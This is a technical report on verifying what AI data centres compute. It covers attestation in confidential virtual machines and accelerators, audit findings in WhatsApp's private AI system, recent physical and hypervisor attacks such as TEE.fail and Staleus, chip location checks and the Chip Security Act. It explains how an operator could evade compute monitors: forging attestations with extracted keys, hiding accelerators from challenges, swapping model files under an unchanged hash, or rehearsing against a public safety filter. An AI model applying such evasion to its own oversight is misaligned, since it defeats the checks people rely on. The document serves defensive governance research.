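David Dalrymple, who conceived the scheme, wanted devices that would enforce a shared set of rules automatically and never report to any authority. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't tell whether someone looking for flaws in software means to fix them or exploit them, and nobody could justify trusting an untested mechanism so completely. Early devices would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need to know where the devices were. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study, covers the non-technical conditions for trust between states.

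The example monitor only reports, so it needs no licences. The prover and the verifier both have to sign the approved list, so either can veto a change. If they can't agree, the old list stays in force and the data centre keeps running.

### What is ready

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues place the guarantee processor among the network taps and pair the sensors with re-running. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to expose violations alone, so that a cheater has to defeat all six.

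They consider the layers that rely on people the closest to ready, although it is unclear how well those would work against a small, loyal team, and AI may reduce the number of potential witnesses by taking over engineering work. They expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

Ansari reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering literature. He sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness, based on his own reading rather than a survey of experts. He grades physical inspection, cloud providers' records and coarse power monitoring as deployable now, and basic attestation on commercial chips as near-term. Attestation that could withstand attack by a state, operation counters on the chip, re-running of training and the guarantee processor all need research. He grades a scheme in which several states must approve each large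 training run as speculative. He doesn't grade a separate tap on the network cables, which is not among his 20 mechanisms.

Ansari's timetable is longer than Petrie and Aarne's. He takes an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development, adds four years for wide deployment, and arrives at six to eight years or more. The estimates are compatible, because his are for new chips spreading through the market, while Petrie and Aarne's shortest ones are for additions to existing machines. Ansari also worries that chip production may spread to more countries between about 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder to require special hardware.

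In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic about data centres that inspectors know about. Of the eight proposals for international agreements they compared, seven use on-site inspectors, four use both mechanisms on the chip and devices outside it, and three re-run declared work. They judge a combination of these methods technically sufficient for these sites, because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the power cut.

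Their weak point is hidden sites. They think most sites that aren't deliberately concealed can be detected down to about 10,000 H100s, the size of the example data centre, and that detection gets much harder below that.

The disagreement over known sites comes largely from that last resort. Baker and colleagues ask whether a data centre can keep working while outsiders confirm what it does. Koopmanschap and Barten need only a reliable way to stop violations, and emptying the building and cutting its power is one. The example monitor cannot block anything, so their confidence does not extend to it. The sources differ less over power monitoring. Ansari calls it "deployable" for noticing a large cluster, whereas Baker and colleagues want sensors that expose undeclared work inside a declared cluster, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

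### The four places compared

The costs below are for 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each.

| | Built-in features | Guarantee processor | Devices on the cables | Inspection computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Basic versions exist; 6–8 years or more for versions fit for treaties | 2–4 years as an easy retrofit; 3.7–7.9 years if integrated | No new accelerators needed at the uplink, but the gateway is still a schematic design | Machines exist; tests against forged records need research |
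| Fit to installed hardware | Only chips that already have the features | Possible with a replacement card; strongest version needs new chips | Good at the uplink and between servers, poor between accelerators in a rack | Good, if it can reproduce the prover's results |
| What it can record | Loaded software, and potentially models and data | Data entering and leaving each accelerator, or only each server | Traffic on the chosen cables, if unencrypted or if the prover shares the keys | Only the declared jobs in the sample |
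| Who must trust whom | Both parties trust the chip maker | Both trust the open design, its factory and the enclosure | Both trust a device they have examined together | The verifier trusts its own machines; the prover trusts its control of the room |
| Cost | Little if the features exist; $300 million to replace the chips | $10–100 million to develop, plus an unknown price per unit | A few devices at the uplink, about 140 at one per 72-accelerator rack, or 10,000 at one per chip | About $1.5 million for 50 accelerators |

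A computer that re-runs a four-terabyte model has to hold the whole model in memory, which takes at least 50 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, however few jobs it samples. The monitor may cost at most 1% of the hardware it watches, or $3 million, and these accelerators would use half of that. The remaining $1.5 million comes to $150 per monitored accelerator, which is too little to put anything elaborate on every chip.

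An interlock also conflicts with two other requirements. All the accelerator's data passes through it, so a fault could stop a job, and whoever controlled its firmware could stop one deliberately. Running software that only reports doesn't remove the physical ability to stop a job. A plug-in module beside the data path would avoid this problem but would be easier to deceive. The same problem affects any part of an uplink gateway that traffic has to pass through, so the monitor should use passive taps wherever it can.

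For a domestic regulator, the best starting point is a device at the uplink that commits to the traffic, an inspection computer that re-runs samples of it, and the attestation features already in the accelerators. The device and the inspection computer together detect an unapproved model that serves customers, because its answers leave the building and the approved models can't reproduce them. They don't detect ten accelerators running an unapproved model for staff inside the building. Attestation could help with those if every accelerator has to report and inspectors can confirm that the list of accelerators is complete.

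Rival states can't rely on attestation in the same way, since the chip maker is probably under the authority of one of them. They could still use the uplink device and the inspection computer, but power meters are too imprecise to find the missing ten accelerators. A guarantee processor that both sides had examined might find them, but it would take years to develop and require loosening the rule against control.

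## Proving what software a machine is running

The domestic version of the example monitor relies on attestation to expose unapproved models that have no users outside the building. A regulator can rely on an attestation only if it covers everything that affects the result, and developers won't accept the method if it slows the data centre much.

### One attestation, step by step

Most cloud servers run virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical server among them and can normally read all their memory. Recent AMD and Intel processors offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never receives. Confidential virtual machines run ordinary software, whereas earlier trusted execution environments needed purpose-built programs.

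WhatsApp uses confidential virtual machines to summarise users' messages with AI without letting Meta, its owner, read them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) explains how a phone checks the server. Suppose the example monitor's logging program also runs in a confidential virtual machine, on an AMD processor.

1. Power-on: the processor starts with code in its own read-only memory, which loads the firmware. The hypervisor later asks the processor to create the confidential virtual machine.
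2. Measurement: a small security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's start-up settings and a starter file system. The result is the launch digest. The starter file system contains the hash of the main file system and checks it before loading it. A program in the main file system then checks each application, including the logging program.
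3. Random number: the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. Session key: the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its encrypted memory.
5. Signed report: the security processor writes a report with the launch digest, the firmware versions, the security settings and hashes that cover the nonce and the new public key. It signs the report with a private key, which it derives from the firmware versions and a secret that AMD fused into the chip.
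6. Certificate chain: the verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key. AMD's certificate confirms that this key belongs to a genuine chip, and a further certificate links it to AMD's root key, which the verifier has had from the start.
7. Comparison: the verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the digest matches the expected program, that the firmware is recent enough and that nobody has switched on debugging.
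8. Release: if everything matches, the verifier sends its secrets over a channel that only the new private key can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Many machines record the stages of booting in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. For each new component, the processor replaces the register's value with hash(old value, hash of the component). The verifier repeats the calculation with the components it expects and compares the final values. A hostile program can extend the register once it is running, but it can't remove the entry the machine made before starting it.

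The nonce and the firmware check are easy to get wrong. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes mistakes in both, from the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of the WhatsApp system before its launch (TEE stands for trusted execution environment). The system originally had no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could have reused its key and report indefinitely. It also accepted the firmware version written in the report, which compromised old firmware could falsify. Meta added a nonce, and WhatsApp now takes the firmware version from AMD's certificate for the chip's key. Old firmware can't falsify that version because it can't derive the key for a newer one.

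In a commercial service, the secret in the last step is usually a customer's data or the key that decrypts a model. Withholding a model's key does little to help the example monitor, because the developer has its own models and can run a copy on a machine that doesn't need the key. The verifier could instead withhold its approval of the key that signs the log. A machine that failed the check would keep working, as required, but its log entries would not be valid.

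### Adding the accelerators

An accelerator has its own memory, firmware and keys, so it needs its own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes the procedure for NVIDIA's H100 and H200. The confidential virtual machine sends the accelerator a nonce, and the accelerator returns a signed report on its firmware and configuration. It signs the report with a key that it created at startup and certified with an identity key built into the chip. The virtual machine checks the certificates, queries an NVIDIA service to see whether the company has revoked any, and compares the report with reference values from another NVIDIA service. The virtual machine and accelerator then agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

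A designer can also forget this check. Trail of Bits' full audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), includes a high-severity finding that the virtual machines running the language models did not verify the accelerators' attestation. According to Meta, the virtual machines now verify it at startup and shut down if verification fails.

Large models need several accelerators that exchange data constantly. On the H100 generation, the fast links between accelerators carry this data unencrypted. Meta accepts the risk for now, partly because the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment for intercepting them, though a state could build such equipment. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt the links among up to eight accelerators, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. With eight accelerators in each server, the example data centre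 would have 1,250 servers, and a full check would take 1,250 reports from processors and 10,000 from accelerators.

Work that spans several servers is harder to protect. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the protection blocks direct transfers between an accelerator and the network card, so data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. They did not measure how much this affects performance, which could matter for training runs on thousands of accelerators.

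Encryption also doesn't keep out an administrator with legitimate access. Many operators manage their applications with Kubernetes, which lets administrators open a command line inside a running virtual machine, even a confidential one. Schambach and colleagues therefore attest the application as well as the virtual machine. A kernel module hashes the running application and signs the result. A separate service, itself in a trusted execution environment, then releases the decryption keys only to an application that matches the user's policy. The module also turns off functions that copy the machine's memory to a file. This extra layer caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine.

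Support on other companies' accelerators is less clear. Gloria Z reports that Google's design for private AI includes protected TPUs, Google's own accelerators, but the blogger elsiejang1 wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. This matters because developers increasingly use several makes of chip, and the monitor has to cover all of them.

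### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured how the protection affects performance on a server with an Intel processor and eight Blackwell-generation B200 accelerators. They ran each workload with the protection on and off, using the same disks, models and accelerators. Answer lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Workload | Slowdown |
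|---|---|
| One accelerator, software adapted to the protection | under 1% |
| One accelerator, standard software | 34–39% |
| Model with 229 billion parameters on four accelerators, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Same model on eight accelerators, answers of 2,048 tokens | about 3% |
| Same model on eight accelerators, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Same model on eight accelerators, inputs of 32,768 tokens | too small to measure |
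| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

The arithmetic runs as fast as before, and almost all the slowdown comes from communication. Each time the main processor sends a piece of work to the accelerator, the encrypted command takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the processor sent about 185 pieces for each step of generating text, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the pieces.

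Encrypting the links between accelerators cuts their bandwidth by another 10–18%, and better software can't remove that loss. The loss matters most in training, where accelerators exchange large amounts of data, and in short answers, where processing the prompt takes up more of the time.

NVIDIA measured losses of 1% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters on the newer B300. NVIDIA sells the technology, but its results are close to Asad and Grunseid's. Older results are much worse. Schambach and colleagues found throughput differences of 35% to 63% on an H200, compared with an unprotected machine. The gap shrank when the server processed more requests together, as expected if most of the slowdown is a fixed delay for each step.

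Neither Blackwell benchmark timed the attestation itself. NVIDIA describes it as typically a single event at start-up that adds no delay to later requests.

For the example data centre, a 3% loss is equivalent to losing 300 accelerators, or $9 million of hardware at $30,000 each. A 10–13% loss in training would be equivalent to $30–39 million. Full protection would therefore exceed the monitor's $3 million limit even in fairly good conditions. It is easier to justify if the developer would pay for the same protection anyway to guard against thieves.

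### Services that already use attestation

Gloria Z examines four companies that use attestation to offer private AI: Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil. In all four, software on the user's side checks the attestation before sending any data, then opens an encrypted channel to the protected machine. The companies also publish records or code that outsiders can inspect.

In WhatsApp's system, an outside company relays the request so that Meta doesn't see the phone's internet address. This makes it harder to send a chosen user to a compromised server. The phone also checks that the hashes of the server's software appear in a log kept by a third company, Cloudflare. Meta has committed to releasing the programs to researchers. It keeps the models and their standing instructions private and records only their hashes. The same division would suit the example monitor, whose verifier has to read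 the logging program but needs only the hash of each model.

The threat is also similar, because these systems have to protect the user from the company that runs them. But each user cares only about the machine that handles their own request, while the verifier has to account for all 10,000 accelerators.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from privacy to safety rules. The aim is to let users check that an AI agent's developer runs the safety filter it advertises, without seeing the agent. The developer puts a public program containing the filter into a trusted execution environment, which measures the program. The developer's private agent is then loaded, and all its inputs and outputs pass through the public program. With each answer, the user can get a signed report containing the program's measurement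 and a hash of the question and answer. The user compares the measurement with that of the published program and recalculates the hash.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They altered the filter's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the user's check caught every change. Running in the protected environment made the filter and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Each report took about 0.1 seconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic server that could run the agent without protection.

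A valid report doesn't show that the answer is safe. In the researchers' test, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content. The program is public, so a dishonest developer can also practise on a copy until it finds a way past the filter. In this experiment Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the proof showed only that the program had called the service over the internet. The user still had to trust the service to run the right filter. Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept only filters that the research community regards as best practice.

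The example monitor could use the same construction with a different public program, one that hashes each model as it loads and includes the hash in every signed report.

### What the measurement has to cover

The launch digest covers only what the security processor hashed. If the operator can supply anything else that changes the program's behaviour, it can cheat and still produce a valid report. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in 12 weeks of work on the WhatsApp system. Eight were of high severity, and several of the 28 were gaps of this kind. It reports that Meta fixed 16 before the launch, partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving eight less serious ones. NCC Group, another security firm, describes its separate assessment of the same service in its *Public Report* (2025).

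One gap was in configuration. The host computer passed the virtual machine a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. The virtual machine read this file after the measurement, and one possible setting would have made it load a hostile program while the attestation remained valid. Trail of Bits found the same weakness in the tables that describe a server's hardware to the operating system. A false table could have added an imaginary device with access to the protected memory. Meta now rejects dangerous settings, and its start-up program checks the tables. The general rule is to measure every input or treat it as hostile.

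Hashing model weights is harder than it seems. A model usually consists of several files, and WhatsApp's system hashed the contents of each file, then hashed those results in alphabetical order of the file names, but left out the names themselves. Suppose a folder contains an approved model and an unused file that nobody examines closely. Trail of Bits explains that someone could rename the files without changing their order, so that the server loads the unused file as the model while the combined hash stays the same. Meta did not fix this problem, arguing that these files can't run unmeasured code and that its internal controls make the attack harder. That may be enough for a service that protects privacy, but not for the example monitor, whose purpose is to tell which model ran. The monitor's hash has to cover file names, order, number formats and anything else that determines how the machine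 interprets the weights.

A failed check also has to stop the service from starting. In WhatsApp's first version, a failed check of the model files produced an error message, but the service started anyway. Meta fixed this too.

A rule about training would require the machine to measure data as well. Training sets are often too large for protected memory, and the training program reads them from an ordinary disk in random order, so a normal hash of the whole set doesn't work. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a multiset hash. The machine hashes each record as it reads it and combines the results with an operation that, like addition, gives the same total in any order. If somebody alters a record on the disk, the total no longer matches the declared data set. The overhead on an H100 was below 11% for common operations. The scheme assumes that nobody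 physically tampers with the hardware.

### Connecting the hash to the source code

A verifier reads source code, but the chip hashes the program compiled from it. Matching hashes are useful only if the verifier knows that the program came from that source. In the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits found that Meta's staff had compiled one of the start-up programs by hand and stored it internally. A single engineer could have hidden a change in that program that outsiders, and even Meta's own security staff, would probably never have found.

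The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file.

1. The prover and the verifier agree on the source code, and list the exact version and hash of every tool and library that goes into the build.
2. Each compiles the program on its own computers.
3. They compare the two hashes. If these match, both know which program the source produces.
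4. The verifier calculates the expected launch digest from that program and accepts no other.

Many ordinary builds fail the third step because the finished file contains details of the machine that built it. Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which a trusted outside service compiles the program and signs a record of how it did so. The parties must then trust the service, and rival states may not agree on one. Meta chose automated builds with such records and says it is working towards reproducibility. Reproducibility is easier for the example monitor, because its logging program can be small and the two parties can design it for reproducible builds from the start.

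### What a correct proof leaves out

An attestation can identify the logging program, but people still have to check that program for bugs. NVIDIA says its protection doesn't cover flaws in applications, attacks on availability, or network and storage security outside the protected area.

The program that runs the models is the larger problem. If it shares a virtual machine with the logging program, it might load a different model from the one the logging program hashed. The verifier then has to examine it too, but developers often change this software and keep parts of it secret. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of their design to text instructions that can't execute commands. The example monitor could similarly treat model weights as private data and everything that executes as public code. This boundary needs care because some common model file formats can contain programs,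 including one that WhatsApp's system used until Trail of Bits objected.

The measurement describes the system at launch, so an attacker who later exploits a kernel flaw can change the running program without changing the launch digest. Gloria Z therefore recommends a minimal system without remote logins or tools for installing software. Tinfoil's virtual machine starts with a measured program that enforces a fixed configuration, checks the accelerators, and adds the results to the signed report.

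The most serious gap for the example monitor is undetected work on the same hardware. Confidential virtual machines can't see into one another, so an operator could run the approved software in one and an unapproved model in another. The approved machine's reports would be accurate but wouldn't show that the other machine existed. NVIDIA's confidential mode also makes the extra work harder to detect, because it blocks the performance counters and profiling tools that could show how busy an accelerator is. Those tools might leak a customer's secrets, but a verifier could have used them to compare the declared work with the actual load.

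Random challenges could narrow the gap. Suppose the verifier has a complete list of the 10,000 accelerators, each accelerator serves one virtual machine at a time, and the logging program answers only for accelerators it holds at that moment. The verifier challenges each accelerator once a day, at an unpredictable time. If the operator hides 0.1% of the capacity, it runs ten accelerator-days of secret work every day. However it spreads that work, an average of ten challenges a day will fall during it. The chance that all of a day's challenges miss the secret work is at most e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

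The operator could try to switch an accelerator back to its declared work before answering a challenge. Gloria Z suggests requiring a quick calculation on the declared model's weights, which the accelerator can finish in time only if the weights are already in its memory. At the fastest encrypted loading speed that Asad and Grunseid measured for one accelerator, about 10 gigabytes a second, refilling the 183 gigabytes of memory on a B200 would take about 18 seconds. A deadline of a few seconds would therefore expose an operator that had removed the declared model, but not one that kept a small unapproved model in memory beside it. The challenges would also take some time away from the developer's work.

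## Why a valid attestation is not enough

Every check built on attestation, including the random challenges, depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret and protecting the programs it attests to. Intel and AMD design confidential virtual machines to withstand a hostile hypervisor, and therefore an administrator who cheats through software, but they don't promise protection against someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to its circuit board.

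That is a reasonable trade-off for their usual customer. A bank that rents servers from a cloud company fears a rogue administrator or a hacker, and relies on the company's guards to keep strangers away from the racks. But in the example data centre the guards work for the prover, so the verifier can't rely on them in the same way.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers published at least six attacks on these protections between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. Three require physical access to the server and three require only control of the hypervisor, and an operator has both.

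| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What failed | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Inside of an Intel server with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of an Intel attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Inside of an Intel or AMD server with DDR4 | About $50 | Shielding of protected memory on Intel, attestation on AMD | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Inside of an Intel or AMD server with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation; secrecy of keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Out of scope; no update can fix current Intel chips |
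| StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor of an AMD server | None | Integrity of programs in a confidential virtual machine | Update |
| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor of an AMD server | None | Secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine | Firmware update |
| Staleus (2026) | Hypervisor of an AMD server | None | Secrecy and integrity of a virtual machine with a valid attestation | In scope; AMD issued an advisory |

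TEE.fail matters most for oversight because it works on recent servers and reaches the accelerators. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on the technology argued that only a well-funded laboratory could carry it out. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with secondhand parts. In RAND's terms, the equipment cost fell from a criminal syndicate's budget to an amateur's, although finding the method took a team of specialists.

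Researchers extracted the attestation signing key from an Intel server that had all its updates and that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted. With that key they could sign an attestation for any program, including one that ran with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while their workloads ran unprotected. They did this without breaking the accelerator, by presenting an attestation from an accelerator in another computer as their own. The verifier relied on the main processor to confirm that honest software was requesting the report, and the stolen key let them forge that confirmation.

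Suppose the prover in the example wants to hide ten accelerators, the 0.1% limit. With eight accelerators to a server, it has to compromise two of the 1,250 servers. It could then replace the logging program on those two with one that reports "model A" every day. The daily challenges would be much less effective, since the false program could forward each one to another accelerator that really held model A. Inspectors who opened the two servers a month later might find nothing wrong, because the prover could remove its equipment once it had the key. Attestation alone would therefore do little to deter a covert adversary.

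### What the vendors answered

In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It noted that the two earlier attacks were specific to third-generation Xeons with DDR4. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged the attack and said it planned no mitigations because such physical attacks are out of scope.

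Both vendors had stated this limit in their technical documents before the attack, so the problem is mainly how buyers use the product. Chuang and colleagues found several services that had adopted the technology so that users would not have to trust the operator. One of them, BuilderNet, is part of the Ethereum blockchain's wider system and processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have read its secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. An oversight system that relied on attestation in the prover's own building would make the same mistake.

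Attacks through the hypervisor, by contrast, break protections the vendor did promise. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) showed in *Staleus* that a malicious hypervisor could read and change everything in an attested virtual machine on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, and that the attack succeeded every time. AMD accepted that this was in scope. Fabricked produces a similar result through a different flaw, and Schlüter and Shinde count BreakFAST as a third attack of this kind, so more such flaws seem likely.

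A verifier can respond to such a flaw by rejecting reports from old firmware, but this does nothing for past reports. Schlüter and Shinde told AMD about Staleus in September 2025 and presented it in August 2026. Whatever a vulnerable machine signed before its update may be true, but the signature no longer shows that. The regulator would have to recheck those log entries by re-running samples of the jobs.

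### Three remedies

Chuang and colleagues trace their attack to the way current server processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version had to cover up to a terabyte. Better encryption at that scale still needs research. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption in existing chips with an update, so the example data centre would need new processors in all 1,250 servers.

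A list of approved processors is available sooner. The verifier accepts reports only from individual chips that it knows are in a secure place, even if other chips have valid certificates. This stops someone who buys a server, extracts its key at home and uses the key to join the system, but not a prover who opens a server that is already on the list.

The most common response is now to prove where a machine is. According to Chuang and colleagues, since the disclosure, services that depend on this technology seem to have moved towards checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre.

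### How a delay gives a location

Satellite positioning works poorly for locating chips because the signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the alternative, in which a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the landmark server measures how long the exchange took.

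If a landmark receives a chip's signed reply 8 milliseconds after sending its message, the signal spent at most 4 milliseconds travelling each way. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip is within about 800 kilometres of the landmark.

The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. If these used up 3 of the 8 milliseconds, the chip would be within 500 kilometres. A cautious verifier doesn't subtract this time, because it can't be sure how fast a cheater's equipment is. A cheater can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The limit for fibre is too low if the cheater is willing to build a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The limit is then 1,200 kilometres.

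More landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be. If a second landmark 1,000 kilometres from the first gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of the second and therefore at least 600 kilometres from the first.

This precision is enough to catch smuggled chips, the use that has attracted most attention. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel by fibre from a landmark in Singapore to Shenzhen and back. A chip that replies in 8 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. Transformer cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 used ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests the system could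 cost less. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also covers comparing the result with a registry of chip locations, which is close to what the example monitor would do.

The best comparison with other methods comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports a description of the work by Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher there. He and two colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They examined methods including video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning, but only physical inspections and the delay check met all four requirements. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay check. Feldgoise still said that the delay check has serious limitations, and recommended inspections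 as a supplement.

Inspections have failed too. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

### What a fast reply cannot show

A circle with a radius of 800 kilometres covers about 2 million square kilometres, more than three times the area of France. If the prover moved ten accelerators to a warehouse 30 kilometres away, they would still reply in time. A landmark inside the data centre would help, but each millisecond allowed for signing adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

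The reply also contains no information about how the chip is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China while its location stays the same. For the example monitor, an accelerator in the right building could still be running an unapproved model, or its server could have been opened.

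A more basic difficulty is that the landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access might extract the key from an accelerator, and a small computer in the approved building could then answer for a chip running elsewhere. Location checks are supposed to make up for attestation's weakness against physical attack, but they partly share it. TEE.fail took keys from main processors, not accelerators, so this is still only a possibility. Tee and Happel propose identifying each accelerator by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key, and they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Telling 10,000 accelerators apart while an operator tries to imitate one of them would be much harder.

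Knowing a machine's location is useful to a cloud company's customer because that location is also safe. But a regulator learns that the machine is in the prover's building, where the prover can open it. Location checks catch accelerators that have left the country and make it harder to use keys taken from machines abroad. They help against tampering on site only if someone other than the prover controls the racks.

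### NVIDIA's feature and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA already has much of the necessary technology. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional feature that estimates where an accelerator is, using its confidential-computing functions and the communication delay to NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, and NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. Under this arrangement, NVIDIA makes and sells the chips being inspected, certifies their keys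 and runs the servers that measure the delay. An independent verifier would want to run at least those servers itself.

Congress is close to making some check of this kind compulsory. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on an account in *IEEE Spectrum*, compares the idea to Apple's Find My for lost phones. *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, records that the bill entered a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill in July. By November the Senate's text included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed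 to put it in the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The semiconductor industry's association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report by *MIT Technology Review*). NVIDIA didn't confirm this, but its announcement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

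The effect of the Chip Security Act will depend on the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Either periodic on-site audits or delay checks would satisfy the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that a company with advance notice can move things before the inspectors arrive. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that sworn statements would also be enough, and that the signal from the chip is the option smugglers would find hardest to evade. If the department accepts the weaker options, the law could be in force without a reliable location check on most chips.

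The Act also covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not apply to an American developer's data centre in Texas. Its checks are meant to establish whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, not what the chip computes. Its main value for oversight would be that other verifiers could build on its landmarks and its working checks on hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

### The suspicion of backdoors

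China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the United States access to Chinese systems. NVIDIA denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches, which are hidden functions for entering a system or shutting it down remotely. The proposed Chip Security Act doesn't require either. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an agreed area.

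Beijing's worry is harder to dismiss than the denial suggests. A delay check needs neither remote control nor access to the customer's data, but the firmware that performs it comes from a company under American law, and an outsider can't easily tell what else that firmware does. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* presents a related objection from American opponents of the bill, that location features would give attackers new openings. Foster also plans a stricter bill for next year, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. The system would then block processors rather than only report on them, as the Chinese regulator feared.

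Rival states could share part of a location check more easily than attestation. Each could run its own landmarks, and neither could fake an early reply on the other's clock. Both would still depend on the chip maker for the keys.

### When attestation can carry weight

Attestation can support a daily "yes" only if someone other than the prover has continuously controlled physical access to the servers since the verifier approved their keys. Guards could do this, as could enclosures that destroy the keys when opened. Occasional visits are not enough, because the operator may be able to obtain a key in one unsupervised night and use it for months.

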